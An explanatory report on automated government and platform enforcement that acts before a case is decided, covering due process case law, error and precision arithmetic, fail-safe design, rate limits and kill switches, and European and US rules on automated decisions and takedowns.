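# Rate limits, kill switches and penalties for automated enforcement that acts before a case is decided

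## What it means to enforce before anyone has decided

Automated enforcement means using software to find people who appear to have broken a rule and to impose a consequence on them. Tax and welfare agencies use it to stop payments and record debts against people, immigration authorities use it to cancel a person's status, and online platforms use it to remove posts and close accounts. The practice is much older than today's AI. In 1977, the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared the federal payroll with the list of people receiving a family benefit to find employees who weren't entitled to it. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) describes this exercise, known as Project Match, as one of the first well-known uses of data matching by a federal agency.

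Adjudication is a decision on one person's case, made by someone with authority to decide it, after that person has had a chance to answer. Enforcement before adjudication means imposing a loss on the person before making that decision. In 2025, for example, the UK tax authority suspended Child Benefit for families whose travel records seemed to place them abroad, and only then asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes this sequence. The adverse action is the step that imposes the loss, whether a suspension, a cancellation, a debt notice, a removal or a ban.

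Enforcement software is an automated decision system if it makes decisions about people or in effect settles them, whether it uses fixed rules or a learned model (a program that derives its rules from past data). Some official definitions are narrower. The US government's 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, available on govinfo, excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. That excludes a lot of automated enforcement, because much of it only compares two lists.

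### One case from match to correction

In an invented example, a woman receives a monthly benefit open only to people with less than $10,000 in savings. The agency's computer compares its list of recipients with bank records and finds $15,000 in an account under her name (the data match). Because the sum exceeds the limit, the software marks her case for action (the flag). The agency writes to her with its finding and an explanation of how to dispute it (the notice), and stops her payment (the adverse action). She appeals, enclosing statements which show that the money is her mother's and that her own name is on the account so that she can pay her mother's bills. An official accepts this. The agency restarts the benefit, pays the missed months and, if it is careful, marks the account so that next month's match does not flag her again (the correction).

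Nothing in the bank's records was false. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on how people can contest government decisions, lists "accurate but irrelevant" data among the things that can go wrong. It also lists wrong or incomplete data, software that does not reflect the law, officials who misread a machine's recommendation, and probabilistic tools, which make some errors even when everyone does everything right.

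Adjudication can come at several points in this sequence, and US law requires much of it before a payment stops. Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988, partly out of concern about adverse actions that stemmed from inaccurate information, as Ortiz recounts. Under the statute, which govinfo publishes, an agency may not suspend, reduce or end a federal benefit based on a match until it has independently verified the information, sent the person its findings with notice of the chance to contest them, and waited for the reply period to end. That period is 30 days unless the programme sets its own. If the match concerns an asset, the agency must confirm the amount, the period, and whether the person really had access to the money for their own use. An official who checked that last point would have closed the case of the mother's account before anyone missed a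 payment.

This is still less than adjudication. If the woman never opens the letter, the 30 days run out and the agency may act without anyone hearing her side. The statute also lets an agency's oversight board waive verification for a narrow class of highly reliable benefit data, and lets an agency act at once if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

A push for faster matching has so far not changed the order of steps. In *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget provided for a four-year waiver of the formal agreements that agencies otherwise sign before matching data through Do Not Pay, a Treasury portal for checking whether a payee is eligible. It kept the duties to verify and to give notice. The waiver runs until September 10, 2029, and the Department of Health and Human Services has invoked it for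 a matching programme of its own, according to a Federal Register notice.

Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, gives more protection, but only to people who object in time. Under the rule in the eCFR's *Maintaining services*, beneficiaries who have received the required notice and ask for a hearing before the date their services are due to be cut keep those services until the hearing decision, unless the dispute is purely about law or policy.

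In tax cases, a person with authority often considers whether a demand is right only after the taxpayer has received it. In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis (2026) compared experts' accounts of how eleven legal systems would treat an invented taxpayer who receives a demand and a fraud penalty from a data-mining algorithm, with no reason given beyond the algorithm's use. In many of the systems, a court would annul the penalty for lack of reasons. But in France, Germany and the Netherlands, the taxpayer must first take the matter back to the tax authority.

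While a benefit continues, delay costs the agency money, so the agency has a reason to settle the question. If the agency stops the benefit before deciding the case, delay costs the recipient money instead, and the recipient has to find documents, time and perhaps a lawyer with less income than before. Someone who doesn't respond, because they gave up or never understood the letter, stays cut off and may be hard to distinguish in the agency's figures from someone it caught correctly.

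Automated enforcement also repeats the same mistake across many cases. Discussing software that applies the law for banks, employers and taxpayers, Morse (2019) observes in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement* that a single act, such as writing a piece of code, produces legal decisions for many people at once. A caseworker who misunderstands joint accounts harms the people on one caseload, but the same error in code reaches every recipient who shares an account with a parent, possibly on the same night.

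### Fail-safe, safe-fail and the default state

Engineers have long dealt with the risk of breakdown through fail-safe design, in which a failure puts the system into a harmless state. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *fail safe* as a way of ending a system's functions that prevents damage to specified things, including life and property, when a failure occurs or someone detects one.

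An engineer must first settle which state is harmless, according to AIChE (2011), the American chemical engineers' institute. Its example is a park ride with raised pods. A failure should bring the pods down, because passengers on the ground are easier to get out and less likely to be hurt. Which state is harmless depends on what one wants to protect. NIST's companion entry, *fail secure*, covers a shutdown that preserves security even though something may come to harm. An electric lock that opens in a power cut protects the people inside a building, while a lock that stays shut protects the contents of a vault.

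Stopping is usually the safe choice for a share-trading program, because a faulty program that keeps sending orders can lose more money every second, while a halted one mostly misses opportunities. A benefit system should keep paying, because people depend on its payments for food and rent. Such a system also polices the people it pays, and a failure in the policing is a reason to halt only the policing. The default state is what happens to a person while a case is undecided or the system is stopped, and someone has to choose it before a failure occurs.

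When payments continue until a case is decided, some of the money goes to people who have no right to it, and part of that is never recovered. Recipients also carry a risk, because under the Medicaid rule, as published in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 42*, an agency that wins the hearing may recover from them the cost of the services it kept providing. The choice is harder on a platform, since leaving a suspected swindler's account open exposes strangers who have no part in the case. *Leveraging SETS resilience capabilities for safe-to-fail infrastructure under climate change* (Kim, Carvalhaes and colleagues, 2022) describes the same kind of choice in flood defences, where planners who allow for failure have to decide what and whom a failure will affect. Setting the default state of a benefit or an account is a decision of that kind, even if the people who configured the software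 never saw it that way.

Fail-safe design works only if somebody or something can detect the failure. That is a weakness in automated enforcement, though not on a park ride, because a wrongful suspension looks the same as a rightful one from inside the system. When the agency's computer flagged the woman with her mother's savings, the match ran correctly and the letter went out on time, so there was nothing to set off an alarm.

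Safe-fail design assumes that the system will fail, and aims to keep each failure small, noticed and reversible. The contrast with fail-safe design goes back at least to the ecologist Holling (1996). *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* contrasts the engineer's wish for "fail-safe design", built on efficiency and predictability, with a search for "safe-fail designs" that expect surprise. One of its examples is the spraying of eastern Canadian forests against the spruce budworm in the 1950s and 1960s. Spraying protected the pulp industry for a time, but it also encouraged more mills and left the forest vulnerable to a worse outbreak than any before. The parallel with a benefits office is loose, but in both cases smooth operation is poor evidence of safety.

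Kim and colleagues offer a more practical model: stretches of road in a floodplain, lowered and reinforced so that storm drains can overflow onto them and the water can run off to wetlands. This deliberately disrupts traffic to reduce damage elsewhere. *The Infrastructure Trolley Problem*, an article on the same approach, however, uses "fail-safe" for infrastructure that its builders did not intend to fail at all, with severe consequences when it does, which is nearly the opposite of a lock that opens in a power cut.

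### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Such a system can be wrong about most of the people it flags, even if it flags few of those who are eligible. Suppose that 1,000,000 people receive a benefit and 1% of them, 10,000, are ineligible. The software flags 90% of the ineligible recipients and 2% of the 990,000 eligible ones. It therefore flags 9,000 people correctly and 19,800 wrongly, so about 31% of the 28,800 flagged people are ineligible. This share is called the system's precision.

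The agency could truthfully describe this software as 98% accurate, since it classifies 979,200 of the million correctly. Most of those correct results are eligible people whom it left alone. The low error rate applies to a very large group and the high catch rate to a very small one, so the errors outnumber the catches. In symbols, if *b* is the share of recipients who are ineligible (the base rate), *c* the share of them that the system catches and *f* the share of eligible people it wrongly flags, then

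precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters.

| Change to the example | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| System catches all of the ineligible | 10,000 | 19,800 | 34% |
| System wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 9,000 | 1,980 | 82% |
| 10% of recipients are ineligible instead of 1% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |

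Better detection of cheats barely helps. A tenfold cut in false flags would help, and so would a population with far more ineligible people in it, but the agency can't control how many people are ineligible. It may not even know the figure, because estimates of fraud and error are often given as a share of spending rather than a share of recipients.

A precision of 31% need not do much harm if officials check each flag before touching a payment, since the 19,800 eligible people flagged by mistake get at worst an unwelcome letter. If the agency stops payments first, those people lose income. If it acts on only 100 flags and checks them before continuing, it can expect to find about 69 mistakes, which ought to be enough to make it reconsider before it acts on the other 28,700.

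### Four controls and four views

That last possibility is an example of a limit on speed and scale. A rate limit caps how many adverse actions a system may take in a given time, and a staged rollout expands the system in steps, each conditional on measured results from the one before. Means of stopping include a kill switch, which lets a named person halt adverse actions at once, and an automatic breaker, which halts them without a human order when a measured error rate crosses a threshold. These go together with reversal, which restores people to the position they held before the wrongful action, including payment of any arrears. After a failure, an incident review identifies the cause, everyone affected and the conditions for restarting. Penalties for wrongful action apply to the enforcer when it harms someone without justification.

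People disagree about whether these controls are enough. Some consider them beside the point because nobody should lose an income, a legal status or an account before a person with authority has heard their case. Defenders of acting first reply that delay also harms people, that money paid to a fraudster is rarely recovered, and that an agency can repay the people it wrongs. Others take a more technical approach and would allow early action within hard limits, with a cap on its pace and a working way to halt and undo it. Still others doubt that an agency will respect any limit while its mistakes cost it nothing, and would make it pay for them.

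Much of this disagreement depends on facts. Repayment is an adequate remedy only if a family can manage until the money comes back, and appeals correct errors only if the people wrongly flagged actually appeal. A rate limit achieves little unless somebody checks the early cases before lifting it. A kill switch works only if an official is willing to use it while the reported savings are still rising, and a penalty that an agency pays out of public funds may have no effect on the people who run the system.

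## The case for deciding before acting

The case for holding a hearing first rests on the harm people can suffer while they wait. A family that wrongly loses a benefit in March may lose its home in May, even if the agency restores the benefit in June and pays all the arrears. Someone has to bear the risk of error until an official decides the case, and an agency can bear it more easily than a household without savings.

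### Goldberg v. Kelly

The U.S. Supreme Court made this argument part of American constitutional law in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New Yorkers had sued officials who had stopped their welfare payments or were about to. One plaintiff, Juan DeJesus, lost his aid for refusing drug counselling, though he said he did not use drugs. His payments resumed the day after he filed his complaint, apparently without anyone determining whether he did.

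By the time the case reached the Court, New York City had introduced some protection. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor then sent a letter giving reasons. The recipient had seven days to request a review by a more senior official and submit a written statement. Recipients could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped, and those who won received the money that had been withheld. The Court found this inadequate because recipients could not speak to the official who decided or question the witnesses against them. Many could not write effectively, and the caseworker who might have spoken for them had usually gathered the evidence for stopping their payments.

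The Court reasoned that stopping aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that a person who has to search for food is in a poor position to fight a welfare office. This is a serious problem with relying on later appeals to correct mistakes.

The hearing the Court required is fairly modest. The recipient must get notice with reasons and a chance to speak and question witnesses, and may bring a lawyer. An impartial official who took no part in the original decision must then base the decision on the evidence heard and briefly explain it. A state can skip this preliminary hearing if it keeps paying until the full one.

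New York had objected to the cost. The Court accepted that money paid to ineligible people during the wait would probably be lost, but thought that prompt hearings and better use of staff would limit the loss. That was optimistic, because officials conceded that they were already missing the state's deadlines, which required a full hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more.

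Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, expected the ruling to hurt the poor. He argued that if agencies could not remove people from the rolls quickly, they would investigate exhaustively before admitting anyone, leaving applicants destitute in the meantime. He also expected the Court's reasoning to lead to free lawyers and full judicial review before any benefits were cut. Within six years, however, the Court had moved toward requiring less process before a cut.

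### Mathews v. Eldridge as a cost comparison

The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces the majority opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, in which the Court declined to require the same kind of hearing for disability insurance. A state agency told Eldridge, a disabled worker, by letter that it believed he had recovered. It gave its reasons and invited further evidence. He replied in writing, lost his benefits anyway and sued for a hearing before termination.

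The Court weighed three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under existing procedures and the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so a recipient may have other income. Doctors' reports are easier to judge on paper than a witness's honesty. Extra hearings would also cost money that might otherwise go to deserving claimants. Eldridge lost, although the Court acknowledged that someone in his position would wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing.

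He did, however, have notice, reasons and a chance to answer before his payments ended. The British families whose Child Benefit stopped in 2025 were asked for proof only afterwards. Even the procedure in the less protective of these two American decisions gave people more say than those families had.

The three-part test can be written as a cost comparison: add a safeguard when the errors it prevents, multiplied by the harm of each, exceed its cost. For a hearing before a payment stops, the condition for each flagged person is

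*d*(1 − *p*)*H* > *k* + *pw*.

*p* is the system's precision, so 1 − *p* is the share of flagged people who are innocent. Hearings prevent a share *d* of the wrongful suspensions, each of which would do harm *H*. Each hearing costs *k*, and *w* is the amount an ineligible person receives during the wait and never repays.

In the earlier example, software flags 28,800 people, only 31% of whom are ineligible. Suppose that a hearing costs $200, prevents 80% of wrongful suspensions and delays action by a month, during which each person draws $800. The hearings cost $5.76 million, and the 9,000 ineligible people draw another $7.2 million. In return, 15,840 eligible people keep their income. Hearings are worth their cost if a wrongful suspension does more than about $820 of harm, which one missed rent payment could easily do.

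If the software wrongly flagged 0.2% of eligible people instead of 2%, its precision would be 82% and the break-even harm would rise to about $5,900. The dollar figures are invented, but in general, the lower a system's precision, the stronger the case for hearing people before acting against them.

Some would refuse to make this calculation. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian forecast shows they would be better off. On this view, a hearing matters partly because it treats a person as someone the state owes an answer. This is a reason to hold hearings even where they correct few mistakes, but it does not settle how elaborate they should be or who should give something up to fund them.

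### What automation does to each term

The comparison requires an error rate, and the parties in *Mathews* disagreed about it, offering figures from 3.3% to 58.6%. The 58.6% figure was the share of reconsidered decisions that were overturned on further appeal. The 3.3% figure was a share of all the agency's adverse decisions, and it left out mistakes corrected at the first review, which typically took two months. Neither figure includes people who wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed.

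An agency can do better by checking a random sample of its flags. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that the *Mathews* balancing cannot be done meaningfully without measured error rates, and that using untested software to end benefits therefore probably violates due process. They also doubt that individual appeals do much to make a whole system more accurate. Their position is in one respect more demanding than a right to a hearing, because the agency has to look for its mistakes even if nobody complains.

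Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, points out that the *Mathews* test works poorly when software repeats an error across many cases. Finding out why a program reached its result has a high fixed cost, but the benefit grows with the number of cases affected by the same fault. Suppose an expert examination costs $100,000. No court would order it to protect one person's $800 a month, but spread over the 19,800 people wrongly flagged in the example, it costs about $5 each if the same fault caused all the errors.

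The value of a hearing, the *d* in the formula, can fall at the same time. Citron describes a benefits system in Colorado that sent one family 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. Some of the system's notices did not explain why benefits had ended, and it kept no audit trail, or record of the facts and rules behind each decision. People can't rebut reasons they haven't been given. Hearing officers may also assume that the computer is right, a tendency known as automation bias. Citron proposes improving hearings with better notices and records, and adding "inquisitorial" quality control, in which the agency itself investigates whether its software is correct.

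Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies hold their powers largely because of their expertise and flexibility. An agency that hands its judgement to software therefore weakens the case for having those powers.

Each error probably does more harm too. If 19,800 eligible people lose a payment on the same day, their appeals join the same queue, and each of them waits longer than someone suspended alone would. Software can flag a case with almost no effort, but a hearing still takes about as much of an official's time as it did before. Automation therefore makes hearings more valuable and harder to provide.

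### Appeals that suspend the action

A suspensive appeal puts the adverse action on hold until someone has decided the appeal. This requires fewer hearings than holding one in every case, because the agency needs to hear only the people who object. Under the Medicaid rule, for example, services continue for those who ask for a hearing in time.

This is the general rule in Germany. Under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection or a court challenge normally suspends an administrative decision. But the same section excludes taxes and other public charges, and section 39 of the second book of the Social Code excludes decisions that withdraw basic income support from jobseekers. These jobseekers are much like the people the *Goldberg* Court thought needed this protection most. A court can still order a suspension, but the person has to apply for one.

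A likely reason, given by the *Mathews* Court, is that most people will appeal if full benefits continue during an appeal. That is a real drawback. Another is that a suspensive appeal is no better than acting first for people who never respond to the letter. Short deadlines increase their number. An Austrian bill to allow fully automated decisions would give people two weeks to challenge one, while the authority could revoke it for up to two months, according to the digital rights group epicenter.works. Parliament was due to debate the bill in the autumn and winter of 2026.

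### Laws that require a human decision

European law has focused more on who decides than on when. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that rest on the person's explicit consent, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The article does not require a payment to continue in the meantime, so an agency with legal authority can suspend it first and provide human review afterwards.

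The word "solely" also leaves a gap. Landau and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who may approve only applicants with a credit score above 580. If the officer rejects someone who scored exactly 580, the software has in effect made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

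The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The relevant provisions took effect on February 5, 2026, and generally allow organisations to make significant decisions by software alone. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, which would cover many disability benefits. For other benefits, automated decisions were restricted with some exceptions and are now allowed with safeguards, but the loss can begin before a person uses them.

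Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in the EU, although the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation in November 2025. Ferrari Zumbini shows in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026) that national rules differ widely. Italy's 2025 law on AI limits the technology to a supporting role and leaves an official responsible for the decision. Germany allows fully automated decisions only where the law leaves no room for discretion or judgement, and officials must consider relevant information that the software can't process.

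A lot of automated enforcement could pass the German test, strict as it sounds, because a rule such as "savings above $10,000" leaves no room for judgement. Whether the woman who helps with her mother's bills really owns the money in their joint account is less clear-cut, and software that only compares balances would not check. Her best protection under German law would be the duty to consider what she sends in, if someone reads it before her payment stops.

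The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives stronger protection to people who get work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Under Article 11, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier may not yet be able to rely on it against a private platform.

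Even this directive gives workers no right to be heard before their account is closed. An employee of the platform can close a courier's account in the morning, send the reasons the same day and consider the courier's reply two weeks later. A human has made the decision, but enforcement has still come before adjudication. A legal duty to have a human decide also cannot by itself ensure that the employee looks at the case carefully.

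### Can hearings keep up?

The most obvious objection is that mass hearings are slow and expensive. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, describe human-run benefit systems that are already failing and warn that more procedure can make their delays worse. American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but less than 60% when applications surged. Nearly half of food assistance denials in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice.

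These figures are mostly about people waiting to receive a benefit, who are harmed by delay, while someone about to lose a benefit is protected by it. But the two groups compete for the same staff, and officials holding suspension hearings are not approving new claims. This milder version of Justice Black's warning seems right.

The hearings would need fewer staff than the number of flags suggests, however. If each hearing in the example took two hours of an official's time, the 28,800 flags would occupy about 35 full-time officials for a year, in a programme with a million recipients. With the more precise software, 13 would be enough. A duty to hear people first gives the agency a reason to improve its matching, because it has to pay for a hearing each time it flags the wrong person. When the agency acts first, much of the burden of a wrong flag falls on the person flagged.

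A harder objection is that the procedure can become a formality, or even cause wrongful loss. Ho and colleagues describe a case in Missouri, where the food assistance agency required an interview that was supposed to let officials hear people. The agency was so short of staff that people could hardly arrange an interview, yet it refused them for missing it. At one centre the queue ran out of the door and the wait exceeded two hours. A federal court ordered monitoring of the agency's performance.

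A right to be heard gives little protection unless the law also specifies what happens when the agency fails to hold the hearing. A shortage of staff costs the agency money if payments continue until the hearing, but saves it money if a missed appointment ends the payments.

Martin and colleagues propose tailoring safeguards to risk, with more scrutiny for systems that have more influence on the outcome. They object to rules that impose the same safeguards on every use of AI in a benefits office, from software that reads scanned forms to software that decides claims. If many people opted out of a program that only checks for blank answers, the agency would have to run two systems and everyone would wait longer. Ho and colleagues likewise want lighter requirements for small pilots with a reliable fallback, because heavy testing rules might lead agencies to keep a bad manual system.

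This is a good argument against requiring hearings based on the type of technology, but a much weaker one against requiring them based on the type of loss, as the Court did in *Goldberg*. A crude comparison of two lists can end a family's income, while a sophisticated language model may only sort the post. Tailoring process to risk would still mean holding a hearing before an agency stops money that someone needs for food or rent. A written exchange might be enough before a smaller cut, and the agency could wait to collect a disputed debt until an official has looked at it.

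Ineligible people still draw money until their hearing, and some may be committing fraud and expecting to be gone by then.

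## The case for acting first and correcting later

Defenders of acting first argue that since an agency can't avoid both kinds of error, it should prefer the kind it can undo. An agency that stops a legitimate payment knows whom it owes and can pay them later, but if it pays a thief, it may never find out who got the money.

Delay also harms people. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) notes that people may not learn for months or years that a criminal has claimed benefits in their name, and that such discoveries make up almost a third of identity theft reports. A drunk driver who keeps a licence until a hearing may kill someone in the meantime. Strangers can copy an intimate photograph many times online before anyone rules on whether the person in it consented.

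British figures partly support the point about money. In *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion in the year to March 2026, or 3.2% of its benefit spending. Recoveries that year came to about £1.2 billion, roughly an eighth as much.

### How much fraud there is

A specialist team at DWP checks a sample of claims, and DWP applies the error rates it finds to total spending. It estimates that 2.2% of spending is overpaid because of fraud, 0.6% because of claimants' honest mistakes and 0.4% because of officials' mistakes. An overpayment counts as fraud if the claimant gave wrong information or failed to report a change, if they should have understood the effect, and if there is evidence or "a suspicion" of fraudulent intent. Because suspicion is enough to meet the last condition, the fraud figure includes cases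 in which nobody has proved fraud.

The overpayment rate varies widely between benefits. For Universal Credit, which supports people on low incomes, DWP overpaid 8.5% of spending, and 7% of reviews found that the claimant did not qualify at all. For the State Pension, it overpaid 0.2%, and the part due to fraud rounds to zero.

This matters because the earlier example assumed that 1% of recipients were ineligible. With the same software and a 7% rate, precision rises from 31% to 77%. A hearing before suspension is then worth its cost only if a wrongful suspension does at least about $4,500 of harm, up from about $820, because far more of the people paid during the wait are ineligible. That is a good argument for acting first in a benefit like Universal Credit, although the software would still cut off 18,600 eligible people per million recipients. The argument supports stopping payments entirely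 only for people with no entitlement. DWP found that 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims were overpaid, so most of those claimants seem to be owed a smaller payment rather than none.

Ministers are under steady pressure to bring these figures down. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) explains why the auditor again gave a qualified opinion on the regularity of benefit spending. Western (2026), a junior minister, told Parliament that the fall in Universal Credit overpayments from 14.7% in 2022 to 8.5% showed the government's commitment to reducing fraud and error. But the 2022 figure was a pandemic peak, and DWP's statisticians describe the current rate as similar to the pre-pandemic rate. The fall does not show that any particular method of enforcement worked.

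The best-known American estimate is much larger and uses a different method. *Fraud Risk Management* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, put annual federal losses to fraud at $233 billion to $521 billion, using data from 2018 to 2022. GAO combined figures for fraud confirmed in court, suspected fraud detected by agencies, and undetected fraud, the amount of which it had to assume. As the Concord Coalition's *New GAO Report Provides First-Ever Estimate of Government-Wide Fraud* explains, a computer repeatedly picked a random value for each input from a plausible range and calculated the total. Ninety percent of the results fell between the two published figures.

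The White House budget office objected that GAO's estimate came from a "simulation model" and not from losses in individual programmes, according to FedManager's *Federal Government Loses Up to $521 Billion a Year Due to Fraud*. GAO stands by the estimate but warns against applying the percentages to any single agency or treating them as a forecast. The estimate covers all federal operations, not just benefits. GAO's recommendations for collecting better data were still open in March 2026.

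Skipping a hearing saves an agency only the money an ineligible person would draw between the flag and the decision. Neither estimate measures that saving. Much of a long-running overpayment may have gone out before anyone noticed it. Finding such a case six months sooner would save more than stopping the payment a month before the hearing.

### What courts allow in an emergency

American courts have long let officials act first when waiting is dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld city ordinances that let officials destroy food unfit to eat without first notifying its owner or holding a hearing. The Court held that the owner had no right to a prior hearing even if the food might have kept for a while in storage. The owner was protected by the right to sue afterwards. According to the LSU Law Center's *The Classic Case of Destruction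 of Bad Food without a Hearing*, the officials' one-sided finding that the food was bad had no effect on that suit, so the owner did not have to overcome a presumption that they were right.

The Court later applied similar reasoning to driving licences. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), it allowed Illinois to suspend or revoke the licences of repeat traffic offenders based on official records and to offer a full hearing only afterwards. The Court thought that requiring a prior hearing in every case would impede road safety and administrative efficiency. But courts had already convicted these drivers of the offences that counted against them, so much of the adjudication had taken place before the state acted.

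In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's licence for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The registrar of motor vehicles had to order the suspension on receiving the police report, and the driver could get a hearing immediately after handing in the licence. The Court reasoned that road safety was a compelling interest, that the hearing was prompt, and that an officer was unlikely to be wrong or lying about whether someone had refused a test.

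Four justices dissented in *MacKey v. Montrym*. Stewart, writing for them, objected that the state took the licence solely on a police officer's account, before the driver could give another version. The title of a law review note on the case, *The Demise of the Emergency Doctrine of Procedural Due Process*, is fair in one respect, because the arrest had already taken the driver off the road that night, and the suspension dealt with a more general danger.

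A benefits agency would have trouble meeting the conditions in *Mackey*. The officer in that case saw the refusal, whereas a data match is an inference from records compiled for another purpose. If 69% of the match's flags are wrong, as in the original example, the agency can hardly call the risk of error small. Immediate hearings are feasible for drivers who hand in their licences one at a time, but not for thousands of people suspended on the same night. *Goldberg* also requires a hearing before an agency stops welfare payments that people need to live on.

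### Removal first on platforms

Private platforms are mostly free of these constitutional rules, and US law provides for them to act first. Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, when less than 5% of the world's population used the internet. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study* (2015), Congress already recognised that copyrighted works could travel around the globe "in a matter of hours".

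The Digital Millennium Copyright Act shields a platform from paying damages for its users' copyright infringements if the platform follows a set procedure, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes. Suppose a critic posts a video review containing short clips from a new film, and the studio objects.

1. The studio sends the platform a notice that identifies the film and the video and states its good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
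2. The platform removes the video "expeditiously". The law sets no number of hours, but people generally expect large platforms to move faster than small ones.
3. The platform tells the critic about the removal.
4. If the critic thinks the removal was a mistake, perhaps because the law permits short clips in criticism, the critic can send a counter-notice.
5. The platform restores the video between 10 and 14 business days later, unless the studio tells it that it has sued the critic.

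Nobody rules on the dispute unless the studio goes to court. The video stays down by default, but if the critic files a counter-notice, it goes back up unless the studio sues. The studio therefore can't keep the video offline indefinitely just by repeating its complaint.

Even so, the critic loses at least two weeks, which could be most of the time that a review of a new film is useful. To contest the removal, the critic also has to give a name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and swear under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith the removal was a mistake. The studio's agent swears only that they have authority to act for the copyright owner, though a sender who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can be liable for damages. A critic who doesn't reply may be in the right but unwilling to risk a lawsuit. The critic can also lose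 the whole account after repeated notices, because platforms must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

Congress left out most of these protections when it dealt with intimate images. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a person shown in an intimate image published without consent can ask a platform to remove it. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief good-faith statement that the person did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This duty took effect on May 19, 2026.

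| | DMCA | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for removal | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Sworn statement from the complainant | Yes, about authority to act | No |
| Duty to tell the person who posted | Yes | No |
| Way for that person to object | Counter-notice | None |
| Restoration | After 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues | No duty to restore |
| Risk to a platform that leaves the material up | Loss of its shield against damages | Civil penalties |

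Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the Act. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the FTC sent the warnings in May 2026. The law firm Reed Smith advises platforms that one complaint showing a valid request and an image still online is enough to establish a breach. But a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune from claims over the removal if the facts made the publication look unlawful, so platforms have a strong incentive to delete when in doubt.

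The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) reports critics' concerns that platforms may get requests to remove lawful material and that the person who posted it has no way to challenge a good-faith removal. The case for speed is still very strong here, because a victim can't recall an image once others have saved it, while someone whose lawful picture disappears for a week has usually lost much less.

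Platforms could tell people that their post has been removed, and let them object while it stays down, without delaying any removals. Copying the DMCA's restoration rule would be a mistake, because an abuser could send a counter-notice and have the image back online in about two weeks. Having a person at the platform review the objection while the image stays offline would protect the victim and still catch some false requests.

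### Automation against fraud since 2025

US governments have used more automation in benefits programmes since 2025, partly in the name of fighting fraud. Gilman reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, alleged widespread fraud in federal programmes, dismissed workers and replaced them with AI meant to detect fraud. Minnesota announced an AI pilot in January 2025 as part of a wider anti-fraud effort. Criminals had stolen money from the state's food, housing and other programmes on what prosecutors and the press called an industrial scale.

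The Minnesota scandal also led the federal health department to act first in a much blunter way. In January 2026 it froze $10 billion in funding to five Democratic-led states. Gilman objects that the freeze reached childcare and welfare programmes with no connection to the crimes. The freeze required no algorithm, and the people who stood to lose services were not the people under suspicion.

Other states are giving some eligibility checks to AI as food assistance and Medicaid move to stricter work requirements and more frequent checks from 2027. Florida lawmakers put money in the state's 2027 budget for an AI system to check eligibility for food assistance, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Axios warns that a small discrepancy, such as slightly different incomes on two applications, can cause an eligible person to lose benefits. In Connecticut,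 Scott, a professor of social work, argued in a July 2026 opinion piece that a late document or a conflicting wage record can push a case towards closure, but he gives no figures for how often this happens.

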